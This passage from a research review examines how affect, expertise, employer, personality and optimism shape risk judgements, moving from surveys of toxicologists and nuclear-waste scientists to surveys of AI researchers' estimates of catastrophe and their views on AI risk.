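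The name "Chemical B" also evokes no images, so this test can detect a general unease about chemicals but not the dread that a word like "dioxin" might cause. The description of a second substance listed uses that included the rubber teats of baby bottles. Most British toxicologists (78.5%) judged its toxicity low to moderate, yet 67.3% disagreed that its presence in the teats was acceptable. The thought of a baby may have influenced them, though the description also called the substance a moderate skin sensitiser in humans, and babies suck on teats for hours.

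### Nuclear waste: discipline, employer and politics

Nuclear waste falls partly within several disciplines, and scientists from those disciplines disagree about its risks. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. The difference in perceived risk could come from knowledge, since a biologist knows what radiation does to cells and an engineer knows how well a storage cask resists fire. It could also come from values, or from the kind of student each subject attracts.

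Independently of discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risk than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private laboratories. American government toxicologists, by contrast, had sided with the academics on animal tests. The difference probably reflects where the nuclear survey took place. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes what appears to be the same sample, drawn from members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico. About two-thirds of those invited had replied. Both states have large federal facilities that produce or use nuclear materials, so a federal employer there was often a source of the hazard, as a chemical company is for the toxicologists it employs.

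Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also examined whether political ideology was linked to judgments of nuclear waste risk. Participants rated the risks of storing and transporting the waste on a five-point scale and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Ideology had no detectable link with judged risk among 907 scientists once the analysis took other beliefs into account, but there was a clear link among 86 state legislators, with conservatives seeing less risk.

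Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that some elite groups' fear of new technologies is partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society. The null result for scientists seems to count against this, but it depends heavily on which "other beliefs" the analysis controlled for. These included whether people thought existing technology could make nuclear waste acceptably safe and whether they thought the only solution was to stop producing it, the two strongest predictors of scientists' judged risk. If ideology affects judged risk through such beliefs, controlling for them will hide its effect.

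Suppose that conservatism correlates at 0.4 with confidence in the technology, that confidence lowers judged risk with a standardised effect of −0.5, and that ideology has no other influence. Conservatism and judged risk will then correlate at −0.2, but the coefficient for ideology will be zero in any analysis that includes confidence. The finding about scientists therefore means that ideology has little influence beyond its possible influence on these other beliefs. That indirect influence may be small, since in the general public ideology correlated at only 0.09 with one of these beliefs, the perceived need for drastic change to protect the environment.

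Trust was a better predictor than ideology. Scientists who trusted the spokespeople of nuclear power plants saw less risk in the waste, even after the same controls. Trust may have lowered their estimates of the risk, or scientists who had already concluded that the waste was safe may have trusted the spokespeople for agreeing with them.

### Familiar stocks and dangerous patients

In finance, experts' familiarity with what they are judging seems to matter more than their profession. Slovic and colleagues, in *The affect heuristic*, describe a 2001 study by Yoav Ganzach of how stock analysts judge risk and return. With unfamiliar stocks, the analysts seemed to rely on an overall attitude, expecting a stock they considered good to have a high return and a low risk, which is the inverse relation again. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk.

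Familiarity alone does not seem to remove the influence of feeling, since the toxicologists presumably knew aspirin and benzene well. One possible reason for the difference between them and the financial analysts is that finance has a standard rule that riskier investments must offer higher returns to attract buyers, and analysts can apply it to a stock they know. Toxicology has no comparable rule that more dangerous chemicals are more useful. Toxicologists also see the effects of ordinary and high doses far more often than those of a hundredth of a worrying dose, so the question about tiny exposures may have been outside what they knew well.

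In *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015) ran four studies to test whether the inverse relation is limited by expertise or by asking about a hazard in specific rather than general terms. In later research on people who enjoy thinking, Sleboda and Lagerkvist still wrote that expertise might exempt a person from it.

A study of forensic psychologists and psychiatrists suggests that long experience with real outcomes doesn't fully protect experts' judgments from the influence of feeling. The clinicians had to decide whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital after reading another expert's assessment of the chance that he would be violent within six months. When the risk was expressed as 20 out of every 100 similar patients committing an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when it was expressed as similar patients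 having a 20% chance of doing so.

The two assessments give the same probability. Slovic and colleagues think that "20 out of every 100" frightens people by making them picture violent patients, whereas "20%" makes them think of one person who will probably harm nobody. In follow-up work, they found that the two formats did call up such images. Discharging a patient is a decision, not an estimate, so a clinician could have believed the 20% in both cases but been more afraid to act on it in one. But the clinicians who read a frequency also labelled the patient as more dangerous.

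### Rowe and Wright's critique

The surveys of toxicologists also found large differences between them and the public. In Canada, 82% of the public but only 51% of toxicologists thought a chemical that causes cancer in animals would cause it in humans. Results like this have supported a common belief that experts judge risks differently from other people, and more accurately.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence for either half of that belief. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, experts and the public also differed in gender, age, education and other characteristics related to judged risk. The Canadian toxicologists, for example, were 77% male and 71% had a doctorate or medical degree, while the comparison group was a representative sample of adults.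 Men in both groups tended to rate hazards lower than women did, so a mostly male sample would have given lower ratings even without training in toxicology.

There was even less evidence about accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier study that had checked both experts' and lay people's estimates of risk against the true figures, and its experts were a mixed group of 15 people. They ran a larger test with insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, and university students. Both groups were quite good at ranking causes of death by likelihood, and Wright and colleagues questioned whether experts are better than lay people at judging the size of a risk.

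The critique weakens claims about how much lower experts' ratings are more than it weakens the finding that experts pay more attention to dose. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the paper by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Nancy Neil had earlier published as Nancy Kraus), reports that college-educated members of the public in the American survey answered only slightly more like toxicologists than other members of the public did. Education in general therefore can't account for most of the difference.

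Differences in gender and age between toxicologists explain little, if any, of the correlation between feelings about chemicals and judgments of tiny doses, because Slovic and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single toxicologist, across 30 chemicals. Personal differences could explain more of the employer comparisons. These compare people trained in the field with each other rather than with the public, but industry and university toxicologists still differ in gender and experience. Barke and Jenkins-Smith separated employer from discipline, which rules out discipline as the explanation, but scientists may still choose employers who share their views.

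Another Canadian result also holds up, and it bears on whether expertise changes how people think about risk. Slovic and colleagues calculated how strongly each of 26 opinions correlated with seeing high risks everywhere, first among toxicologists and then among the public. The two sets of correlations correlated with each other at 0.84. Toxicologists saw much less risk than the public on average, but largely the same opinions distinguished worried people from relaxed ones in both groups.

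### From toxicology to AI

Toxicologists can use data on how harm grows with the dose of a chemical, and they can observe the same kind of poisoning many times, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe can do neither.

Feeling could play a larger role in estimates of AI catastrophe than in expert judgments in these other fields. Neil and colleagues call the bias they found among industry toxicologists a natural outgrowth of scientific ambiguity, and there is far more ambiguity about AI catastrophe than about whether a tumour in a rat predicts one in a human. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* makes the similar point that scientists' values and worldviews influence them most at the limits of their expertise. Ganzach's analysts relied on an overall attitude when they judged stocks they did not know. Estimates of AI catastrophe also lack feedback. A toxicologist who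 overestimates a chemical's danger may learn that thousands of exposed workers stayed healthy, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 40% will get no such feedback for decades.

When evidence is weak, experts also have more room to disagree for reasons other than feeling, so feeling could predict their estimates less well even if it influences them more. In the earlier model of the affect heuristic, feeling contributes β²·Var(a) to the variance of judged risk, and the evidence and random error contribute the rest. Suppose feeling contributes 1 and everything else contributes 3. Feeling then accounts for a quarter of the variance, and its correlation with judged risk is −0.5, as it was for the typical toxicologist. Now suppose β grows by half, which raises feeling's contribution to 2.25, while disagreement over the arguments raises everything else to 12. Feeling then accounts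 for 16% of the variance, and the correlation is about −0.4. A long dispute over whether a superintelligent system would seek power could easily have this effect, because people who feel the same about AI can reach very different conclusions.

The −0.50 correlation also can't be applied to AI researchers, because it describes how an individual toxicologist's ratings vary from chemical to chemical. If all 97 toxicologists had the same feelings as one another about each chemical, each could still have a correlation of −0.50, but feeling would explain none of the disagreement between them. Catastrophe estimates concern one hazard, and the question is why people disagree about it. Answering that requires measuring many AI researchers' feelings and estimates.

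Toxicology's employer comparisons are closer to the AI case because they concern differences between people. Toxicologists in industry and scientists at federal or private laboratories generally saw less risk than their university colleagues. This pattern may not hold in AI, where some companies that build the technology also employ people to look for ways it could cause a catastrophe.

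## Attitude toward AI and judged catastrophe among AI researchers

If the affect heuristic works among AI researchers as it does among students rating nuclear power, then the more benefit researchers expect from AI, the lower their catastrophe estimates should be. The AI Impacts survey didn't measure how participants felt about AI, but in its question about the overall impact of HLMI, each participant gave one figure for "extremely good" outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and another for "extremely bad" ones.

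Grace and colleagues found that 64% of participants gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Most (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

These figures rule out only a crude version of the prediction, in which enthusiasts see no danger at all. The affect heuristic predicts that more hopeful people tend to see less danger. If every optimist had answered 5% for "extremely bad" and every pessimist 40%, hope and judged danger would still have been strongly inversely related.

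Of all participants, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among net optimists, who made up 68% of the sample, the share was 48%, which implies about 79% among everyone else. Optimists were therefore less likely to see a serious chance of disaster, as the heuristic predicts. But part of that gap comes from the definition of a net optimist. Anyone who moves 20 percentage points of probability to "extremely bad" also raises their total for bad outcomes, and may no longer count as a net optimist as a result.

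### Five answers that must add up to 100%

Comparing the two extreme answers directly has a similar problem. Because the five probabilities must sum to 100%, a participant who raises one has to lower at least one other. Suppose a researcher gives the five outcomes, from best to worst, weights of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Dividing by the total of 10 gives 20%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10%. She then reads about a new cancer drug and raises the first weight to 7. The total is now 15, so her figure for "extremely bad" falls from 10% to 6.7%, although she has learned nothing new about AI's dangers and still thinks that outcome is half as likely as "on balance bad".

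The same thing happens across a group of people. Call the five answers p₁ to p₅. Their total is the same for everyone, so it can't covary with any single answer:

Var(p₁) + Cov(p₁, p₂) + Cov(p₁, p₃) + Cov(p₁, p₄) + Cov(p₁, p₅) = 0

The four covariances must therefore add up to −Var(p₁). If people treat the five outcomes alike on average, each covariance is a quarter of that, and the correlation between any two answers is −0.25. Statisticians often model such answers with a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which is equivalent to drawing five independent random weights from the same distribution and dividing each by their total. The probabilities assigned to good and bad outcomes are negatively correlated in this model even though it includes no attitude toward AI.

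When some outcomes get larger shares than others, the forced correlation changes. In a general Dirichlet model, the correlation between "extremely good" and "extremely bad" is

−√[m₁m₅ / ((1 − m₁)(1 − m₅))]

where m₁ and m₅ are the average answers. With the 2023 average of 9% for "extremely bad" and, say, 20% for "extremely good", the formula gives −0.16. A correlation of around −0.2 in the real data would then be weak evidence of anything psychological. The affect experiments didn't have this problem, because students rated risk and benefit on separate scales and could give nuclear power the top score on both.

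One way to avoid the problem of the fixed total is to calculate p₁/(1 − p₅), the chance of an extremely good outcome if the outcome isn't extremely bad. Suppose one researcher gives 40% to "extremely good" and 20% to "extremely bad", while another gives 50% and 0%. The ratio is 50% for both, so they differ only about the chance of an extremely bad outcome, even though the second looks more hopeful. In the Dirichlet model this ratio is independent of p₅. If researchers with high ratios tended to give low answers for "extremely bad", the fixed total couldn't be the reason. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can run this test.

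### Belief in powerful AI

Beliefs about how much AI will matter can shift the correlation in the opposite direction. Participants had to assume that HLMI will exist, but they could still disagree about how much difference it would make. Someone who expects it to remake civilisation may put a lot of probability on both extremes, while someone who expects it to change life about as much as the spreadsheet did has little reason to put much on either.

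Let *q* be the probability a researcher gives to AI transforming the world, and let *g* and *b* be the probabilities they give to an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome if it does. For simplicity, assume that neither outcome can happen unless AI transforms the world. The researcher's answers for the good and bad outcomes are then *qg* and *qb*. The table shows four invented researchers. The enthusiastic ones have *g* = 60% and *b* = 10%, and the apprehensive ones have 40% for both.

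| Chance that AI transforms the world | Feeling about AI | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Enthusiastic | 48% | 8% |
| 80% | Apprehensive | 32% | 32% |
| 20% | Enthusiastic | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | Apprehensive | 8% | 8% |

Feeling has a large effect here. Of two researchers who agree about AI's power, the apprehensive one gives four times the catastrophe estimate of the enthusiastic one. Yet across all four, the correlation between the two answers is +0.33. If *q* is unrelated to feeling, the covariance is

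Cov(qg, qb) = E[q²]·Cov(g, b) + Var(q)·E[g]·E[b]

where E means the average. The first term is negative, because enthusiasm raises *g* and lowers *b*. The second is positive whenever people disagree about how much AI will matter, and in this example it is about twice as large. So a survey in which hope and fear rise together could still conceal a strong influence of feeling. To find it, researchers would have to compare people who hold similar views about AI's power.

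Differences between regions fit this account. Participants in the AI Impacts survey who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 15% for extremely good outcomes and 10% for extinction, compared with 10% and 5% in the whole sample. If they simply liked AI more, their median for extinction should have been lower than average. They also expected HLMI significantly sooner than participants with first degrees from North America, a difference Grace and colleagues also found in 2016 and 2022. This suggests that they have greater faith in what AI will be able to do.

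The regional medians are weaker evidence than they look, though. A gap of 5 points may again come from a preference for round numbers. People who are unsure may also spread their answers evenly, and someone who gives 20% to each of the five outcomes will be above the median at both extremes without having any particular view about AI. A group can also have high medians for both extremes because some members are very hopeful and others very afraid, even if few are both.

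Beliefs about timing also don't always move with beliefs about extreme outcomes. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, yet the average probability of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly. This counts somewhat against the idea that faith in AI's progress raises both probabilities, although someone who already assumes that HLMI will exist could come to expect it sooner without changing their view of its effects.

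The University College London survey also suggests that belief in powerful AI can go with both hope and fear. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, but the questionnaire didn't define it. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Here too, the researchers who worry about these risks and those who want fast development may be different people, since 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named some other worry or none.

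In the same survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% said that the risks are greater. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question gave a chance of at least 10%. If both figures described the same researchers, at most 13% of them could lack a favourable or balanced view, so at least 34% would hold such a view and also give extinction a chance of 10% or more. This estimate is rough, because the samples differ and "balanced" includes some people who are lukewarm about AI. Still, a favourable attitude to AI is so common among researchers that it can't by itself separate those with high estimates from those with low ones.

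Better evidence comes from a 2025 study, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their judgements of both AI's risks and its benefits. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits, and was about twice the size of the group with a simply positive view (20.6%). Among the public, only 21.2% saw both. The study concerned AI's effects on society in general, so scientists in the largest group may have been thinking of lost jobs or false information rather than extinction. Still, the results suggest that many AI scientists don't feel simply good or bad about AI.

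### Field's survey of tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

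Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 interviews with AI experts, using the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety.

| Statement, shortened | % agreeing | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
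| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
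| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed that future AIs will be tools also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. In the opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", AIs will develop drives of their own and researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the evidence is a set of correlations between statements, which would also appear if most researchers fell somewhere between the two views.

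How soon participants wanted AGI was closely linked to whether they thought AI could be turned off. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly an average of 3.4, while those who thought we should never build it gave 1.8. Wanting AGI soon is the survey's closest measure of a favourable attitude toward AI, so the affect heuristic would predict this link. But being confident that a dangerous AI can be switched off is also a good reason to worry less about building one.

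The differences between roles are based on very few people. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so probably only seven answered, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. With seven people, each average has a standard error of nearly half a point. Chance could explain the 0.3-point gap between academics and industry researchers over whether risks are overstated, but the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is too large for that.

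Besides differing from the others about danger, safety researchers were more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI and much less inclined to think AGI is too far off to worry about. This corresponds to a higher *q* in the earlier model. Their views on whether AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation were fairly close to everyone else's, but they differed far more over whether people could turn such an AI off.

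Field measured agreement with statements, not feelings or probabilities, despite the "P(doom)" in the paper's title. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and keeps hearing estimates of 50% can agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", and so can one who puts it at zero. In the survey, 43% of participants agreed with that statement and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Grace and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2023. Of those asked, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, while 70% of those who answered another question wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

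### Familiarity and the reading experiment

Field favours a different explanation of scepticism, that many experts haven't encountered the arguments. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. While 21% knew it fairly well or well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For *scalable oversight*, ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%.

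Participants who knew AI safety terms were more worried about catastrophic risks. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that these risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Of the participants who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

That second difference is smaller than it looks. If 23% of participants knew scalable oversight well, that is 20 to 26 people, and 15% of them is three or four. The group probably included the seven safety researchers, whose answers about the off switch averaged 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed by answering 4. Without those seven, the share who agreed would be about 23%, and the gap would depend on the answers of fewer than 20 people.

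The direction of influence is also unclear. Learning about instrumental convergence might make someone worry, but someone who already worries is more likely to read about it. The AI Impacts survey had a much larger sample and asked for probabilities, but its result is ambiguous in the same way. Participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

Field's experiment could in principle have settled the question. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid, emotional scenario. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* news story about AI misuse that mentioned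 neither AGI nor extinction. If ignorance of the arguments keeps researchers calm, Russell's excerpt should have worried them more than the news story did. If feeling matters most, Aschenbrenner's scenario should have had the largest effect.

Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two worldviews are robust.

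The experiment was probably too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two such groups would have a standard error of about 0.24. The one-sided texts that Efendic and colleagues used shifted average ratings by at most about one point on a ten-point scale. That would be a little under half a point on Field's scale, and an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. A text that takes under five minutes to read is also a weak intervention for someone who has worked on AI for years.

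### How fast researchers want AI to advance

The preferred pace of AI progress is another possible measure of attitude, and more people have answered questions about it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked participants which speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years would leave them most hopeful about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Slightly more participants chose faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%).

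Opinion seemed to have shifted by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). If the two figures measured the same thing, that would be a rise of over 15 percentage points in three years.

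The five options in 2023 didn't include stopping. Participants were also choosing a speed for AI in general, and a researcher who builds systems to read X-rays may want that work to go faster and the race for superintelligence to go slower. Participants also had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that slowing down would let less careful competitors take the lead. Without that assumption, fewer people would probably have chosen a slower pace in 2023, and the real change since then could be larger than it appears.

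Even a real shift wouldn't necessarily mean that researchers like AI less. In 2023 they estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and someone who thinks a danger is more than 20 years away has little reason to slow down now. By July 2026 the danger seemed closer to many people building AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

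Many of the signatories don't seem to dislike AI much. Their statement begins with the hope of "a dramatically better future". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that the benefits "will be enormous, from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos", and wanted the tools ready before anyone needs them. The signatures can't show how common it is to see both promise and danger in AI, because the statement mentions both, and employees who saw only one had less reason to sign.

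Preferred pace is also a poor substitute for a catastrophe estimate. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 4%, but thinks two more years of safety research would halve it, has a strong safety reason to want a slower pace. One who puts it at 20% has no such reason if they think delay would not reduce it.

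## Optimism, pessimism and personality

A person can like AI and still expect most things in life to go badly, as the invented engineer Ines does. Dispositional optimism is the general expectation that things will turn out well. Psychologists usually measure it with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985 and revised with Michael Bridges in 1994. In the revised version, people rate their agreement with ten statements from 0 to 4. Three are optimistic, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", three are pessimistic, and four are unscored and disguise the test's purpose. The pessimistic answers are reversed and added to the optimistic ones, for a total score from 0 to 24.

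The test is useful here because none of its statements mentions technology. A questionnaire about optimism toward AI would mostly measure whether people like AI. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* describes one such scale, intended to detect an overly rosy view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. In an international sample of 543 people, scores on the scale correlated strongly with answers to single questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI.

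Dispositional optimism is also different from unrealistic optimism, which the psychologist Neil Weinstein described in 1980. He asked college students how their own chances of events such as divorce or a heart attack compared with those of their classmates. On average, they thought bad events were less likely to happen to them than to others, and good events more likely. They couldn't all have been right, because students can't on average be less at risk than the average student. Weinstein's method can't show whether people are too optimistic about human extinction, because everyone has the same chance of dying in it.

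### A cheerful researcher who expects disaster

Tomasz, a hypothetical alignment researcher, scores 22 out of 24 on the Life Orientation Test. He expects his children to do well, his garden to recover from the frost and his football team to avoid relegation. He also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%.

Tomasz's optimism is consistent with his estimate. Most of the statements that count toward his score concern his own life ("If something can go wrong for me, it will"), and a specific argument can override a general expectation. Optimism may still lower catastrophe estimates. A person of average temperament with his knowledge might say 57%, or odds of about 4 to 3. If optimism halves those odds, to 2 to 3, Tomasz will say 40%.

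Even if each standard deviation of optimism halved the odds that a person gave to human extinction from AI, optimism would explain little of the disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction from several sources. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts their estimates into yearly risks. Converted back to risks by 2100, the figures for AI run from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding answers of exactly zero. If the natural logarithms of the odds roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4. Halving the odds lowers the logarithm by 0.69, so optimism and the estimates would correlate at about −0.17, and optimism would account for about 3% of the variation. For a correlation of −0.5, each standard deviation of optimism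 would have to divide the odds by seven or eight.

### Fear and anger

The affect heuristic model placed every feeling on one scale from bad to good. Fear and anger are both bad feelings, but they seem to push risk estimates in opposite directions.

*Beyond Valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) links lasting tendencies toward fear or anger to how people assess risk. It attributes this link to the assumptions each emotion leads people to make about a situation and then carry over to other judgements. Frightened people tend to feel that events are uncertain and out of their control, while angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it.

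In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), the same two psychologists found that fearful people gave pessimistic risk estimates and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. The pattern appeared both when people already had the emotion and when the experimenters induced it, so the risk estimates can't simply have caused the emotion. Differences in how much control people felt they had helped account for the effect statistically.

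After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues found a similar split among Americans. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), those who were mainly angry generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than those who were mainly afraid, and supported tougher policies. The emotions also affected how people judged everyday risks, such as catching the flu.

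A survey that asked AI researchers only how good or bad they feel about AI could therefore miss a real effect. If fear doubles the odds that a researcher gives to catastrophe and anger halves them, a sample with equal numbers of frightened and angry people will show no average effect of negative feeling. An illustrator who is angry that AI companies copied her work might give a lower estimate than a nervous engineer at one of those companies. But someone who is angry with the companies because they seem likely to kill everyone would give a high estimate.

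### Personality and views of AI among the public

For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023, recruiting them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. One of two randomly assigned groups first spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot. Everyone then answered questions about AI and filled in questionnaires on personality, self-esteem, loneliness, social skills and interest in technology.

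In a study of 402 people, those who were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. People had more favourable views if they were more agreeable (cooperative and kind), more familiar with technology, or in better "social health", which combined sociability, social competence and self-esteem. In a sample this size, a correlation of about 0.10 is statistically significant but accounts for only 1% of the variation, so the study is better evidence of the direction of these links than of their importance.

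Although the paper's title suggests that participants estimated a probability, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, gives this statement as an example of what the study counted as p(doom) views. Most participants disagreed. Because neuroticism is partly a tendency to worry, it would correlate with a statement that begins "I worry" even if anxious and calm people assigned the same probability to a takeover.

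Stein et al. (2024) also found that agreeable people liked AI more, in a sample of 298. They tested all of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), but reported only agreeableness, age and belief in conspiracies as predictors. The finding for agreeableness is therefore more consistent than the one for neuroticism, though agreeable people may simply rate most things more kindly.

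Experts may not show the same links as the public. Familiarity with technology went with a favourable view of AI in Guingrich and Graziano's sample, but familiarity with AI safety went with more concern about catastrophe in Field's survey. The two kinds of familiarity are different, since someone can know how to set up a phone without knowing the arguments about superintelligence.

### Personality tests given to alignment researchers

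No published study seems to have collected both a personality or optimism score and a catastrophe estimate from the same AI experts. The closest is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that these researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism.

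This could mean that anxious people are drawn to alignment research, but the comparison scores came from the study that validated the questionnaire, and the two samples differed in more than profession. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and the great majority were men. Young adults tend to score higher on neuroticism than older people, and men tend to score lower than women, so it isn't clear whether matching the samples by age and sex would widen or narrow the gap. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, so the results may also reflect who reads the forum.

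Berg and his co-authors tested whether personality predicts opinions within the group. They used a machine-learning method to predict each researcher's answers to questions about alignment from their scores for personality, moral values and habits such as self-control, and it did better than chance. The statement closest to a judgement of danger was support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, though someone who expects catastrophe can oppose a pause for other reasons. The most useful score for predicting support for a pause was how much the person valued liberty. If anxiety were the main reason people want a pause, neuroticism might have been the most useful score instead.

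The survey also asked about general optimism, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". Some of the people leading alignment organisations were extremely optimistic. Only about 22 people, or 18% of the sample, helped to lead an organisation, but people much like Tomasz do seem to exist. Berg and colleagues suggest that good leaders need to believe their efforts will pay off. Someone who thought catastrophe either certain or impossible would have little reason to found an organisation to prevent it.

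Indirect evidence comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and many of whose members work on AI risk. A comment on *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community* calls the links between members' personalities and the causes they considered most important "only small". Members' choice of cause doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone may judge AI very dangerous but think fighting malaria would do more good.

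Measuring the link directly would take little effort. A study would need about 270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.17, roughly a tenth of the number who took part in the AI Impacts survey. Answering the six scored statements from the Life Orientation Test as part of such a survey would take each participant a minute or two.

### The general factor of doom

A pessimistic temperament might affect many judgements at once. Heninger (2022) suggests in *Against a General Factor of Doom* that people first form an overall sense of how bad a situation is and then answer specific questions to match. He thinks they should instead judge each question separately and combine the answers into an overall probability.

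The idea came from a survey of climate experts that Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger published in 2019. Experts who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by scattering sunlight. Heninger thought this was backwards, because people who expect emissions cuts to fail should be more interested in an alternative.

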